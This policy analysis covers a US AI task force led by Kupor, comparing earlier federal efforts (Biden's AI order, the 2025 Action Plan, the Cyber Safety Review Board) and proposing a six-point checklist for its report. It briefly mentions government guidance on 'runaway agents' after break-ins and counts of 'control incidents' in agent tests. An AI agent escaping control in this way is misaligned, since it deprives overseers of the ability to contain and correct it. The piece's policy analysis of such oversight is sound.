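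Employers can tell Kupor things that official statistics show late or not at all. Suppose a bank has 1,000 people in its call centers and stops replacing those who leave. If 20% leave each year, 512 remain after three years, even though the bank has laid nobody off. A count of layoffs would miss this, so Kupor should also ask companies about their hiring plans. He should talk to workers too, who will notice when their employer stops advertising jobs. Neither his list of industries nor Trump's longer list of groups to consult specifically mentions unions.

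The White House said in March that the science advisers would focus on the opportunities and challenges that new technologies create for American workers, but none of the three areas in the October study is about work. Kupor may therefore have to rely on outside research. One such report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, came out in December 2026 from a private task force run by Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank. Its 19 recommendations cover labor data, access to AI, education, support for workers and the distribution of economic gains, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). The EconoTimes headline makes this private task force easy to confuse with the White House's.

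The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, led by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former House speaker Paul Ryan, plans to develop its advice over about a year, which will probably be too late for the task force's final report.

For the wider report, Kupor expects Jay Clayton to follow the intelligence agencies' views and the whole group to stay in close touch with AI companies. The task force does not appear to have asked the public for written comments. The science advisers used to accept written comments of up to ten pages at any time, and the White House let members of the public speak for two minutes at council meetings. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA chief AI officer, supports some self-regulation but argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that safety and public trust will require working with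 major stakeholders, including the government.

Kupor has said the result won't be a "Ph.D. dissertation" and that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among agencies. Earlier federal efforts suggest that a report's length matters much less than whether somebody has to act on each recommendation.

### Three earlier efforts

| Effort | Time allowed | What it delivered | Who acted on it | What lasted |
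|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Mostly up to a year for each task | More than 100 completed actions in the first year | Federal agencies | Agencies' chief AI officers and some technical guidance; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Trump's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 180 days to write the plan; few dates for carrying it out | More than 90 recommended actions | Agencies, on most of the recommendations | Still in force, with much of the work unfinished |
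| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–2025 | 90 days for the initial review; no fixed limit afterwards | Three reports; a fourth review unfinished | Mainly Microsoft, after the third report | The published reports and Microsoft's changes; the government disbanded the board in January 2025 |

Biden's order is the best evidence that agencies complete tasks that have deadlines. It assigned most tasks to a named agency and set a deadline in days. After a year, the Biden White House said that agencies had completed every task then due, more than 100, on schedule. That was the administration's assessment of its own work, but the Government Accountability Office independently checked 13 tasks on management and hiring and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them.

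Completing a task often meant publishing guidance or setting up a council, which is much easier than making a model safer. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Most of the parts that survived had a basis outside the order. The new administration's budget office rewrote the rules on agencies' own use of AI but kept the chief AI officers. NIST's guidance on generative AI is still available, because NIST can publish voluntary guidance without an order from the president. The compulsory reporting scheme for developers ended with the order because it had no permanent rule behind it.

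In January 2025, Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a replacement plan. They received more than 10,000 public comments and published the plan on 23 July, one day after the deadline, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Kratsios, one of the council's chairs, directs the office that led the work, so he has experience producing an AI strategy under a deadline.

The plan is harder to assess than Biden's order. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* counts more than 90 policy actions, while the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations. The Wilson Center found progress on a majority of them but had yet to see tangible results in infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports. "Progress" can mean a finished program or a first meeting. Researchers at CSET built their own tracker to record which office was responsible for what.

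The three executive orders Trump signed alongside the AI Action Plan set specific targets and timelines and named the officials responsible. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* contrasted the orders with many of the plan's other recommendations, which did not make clear how agencies would carry them out.

The 2025 AI Action Plan named agencies in its recommendations on incident response but set no dates. It recommended that NIST work with industry to include AI in incident response standards, and that the government update CISA's response playbooks to cover AI systems. It also proposed a center for sharing information about threats to AI. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on runaway agents almost 15 months after the plan, following the summer's break-ins. By then, the task force was starting its own review of the reporting channels. According to *One year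 in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026), the White House's response to security problems had also moved away from the plan by July 2026, which added to uncertainty in the market.

The Cyber Safety Review Board is the closest precedent for investigating AI incidents. Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year with members from government and industry. It investigated a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, a group of young hackers called Lapsus$, and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Each review took at least five months, while the task force has four months to cover a much broader subject.

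In the Microsoft case, hackers used a stolen digital key to read the email of more than 500 people, including Raimondo, then the commerce secretary. The board concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticized the company for taking months to correct an inaccurate explanation of the theft. The board couldn't fine Microsoft or even compel it to answer questions. But in June, Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

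Microsoft had other reasons to act, including angry government customers and an earlier security program of its own, but a public account of specific failures made it difficult for the company to continue as before. The board also handled conflicts of interest sensibly. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, a competitor, and stayed out of the Microsoft review. The science advisers could likewise stay out of discussions about their own companies or direct rivals.

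The board's weakness was that it existed by executive order. The Biden administration had asked Congress in 2023 to establish it in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress never did. When Trump returned to office, Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in the middle of a review of Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and the public never got that report.

With only three cases and a change of president in the middle, it is hard to separate the effects of good design from those of politics. But specific deadlines seem to have helped agencies deliver, a named company and a published text helped change behavior outside government, and results were more likely to last when they were based in law or in an agency's ordinary work. None of the three efforts had all of these features.

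### A checklist for the task force's report

A recommendation that "the government should strengthen incident reporting" would give nobody anything to do the next morning. A better one would read: "By 1 May 2027, CISA will open a 24-hour desk for reports of AI incidents, with ten staff, and will publish the number of reports every quarter." Readers could check six things in each major recommendation or in the report as a whole:

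1. **A named agency.** Several agencies already have a claim to incident reporting, so a recommendation addressed to "the government" lets each wait for another. One agency should have the final responsibility even if others help. This matters more than usual because the task force itself will probably dissolve when it reports.

2. **A date.** Without one, nobody can say that an agency is late. The report should also say who will check. Britain has a public *AI Opportunities Action Plan dashboard* (2026) showing progress on each action in its national AI plan. After a year, the government had met 38 of 50 commitments but only half of those on regulation, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026). An overall score would have hidden that weakness.

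3. **Money.** Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, once holidays and sickness are included. Two desks need ten, which at $200,000 each for pay and benefits costs $2 million a year. This is a small amount for the federal government, but CISA would have to take the staff from other work if nobody provided it. Naming a sum doesn't guarantee that Congress will pay. The National Security Commission on AI asked for $40 billion in 2021, as ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* reported, but the figure at least gave Congress something definite to accept or reject.

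4. **A legal basis.** CISA can accept voluntary reports today. Making developers call the desk would require an order under an existing law or a new act of Congress, and the report should say which. Where Congress has to act, draft text would save time. The 2021 commission supplied some with its recommendations, and committees could adapt it for their own bills. A system that depends only on an executive order could disappear as quickly as the review board did.

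5. **A published text.** Companies, states and Congress can't follow a recommendation they haven't seen, and critics can't find its mistakes. Details of unpatched flaws or intelligence sources could go in a classified annex. The White House has kept its August framework for testing models largely secret, so publication isn't something to take for granted.

6. **A way to count incidents.** Suppose developers report 20 control incidents in 2027 and 60 in 2028. That looks like a failure. But if they ran one million agent tests in 2027 and six million in 2028, the rate fell from 20 per million to 10. The report should therefore ask for the number of tests as well as the number of incidents, with the same definition every year. It should also ask how closely companies monitored those tests.
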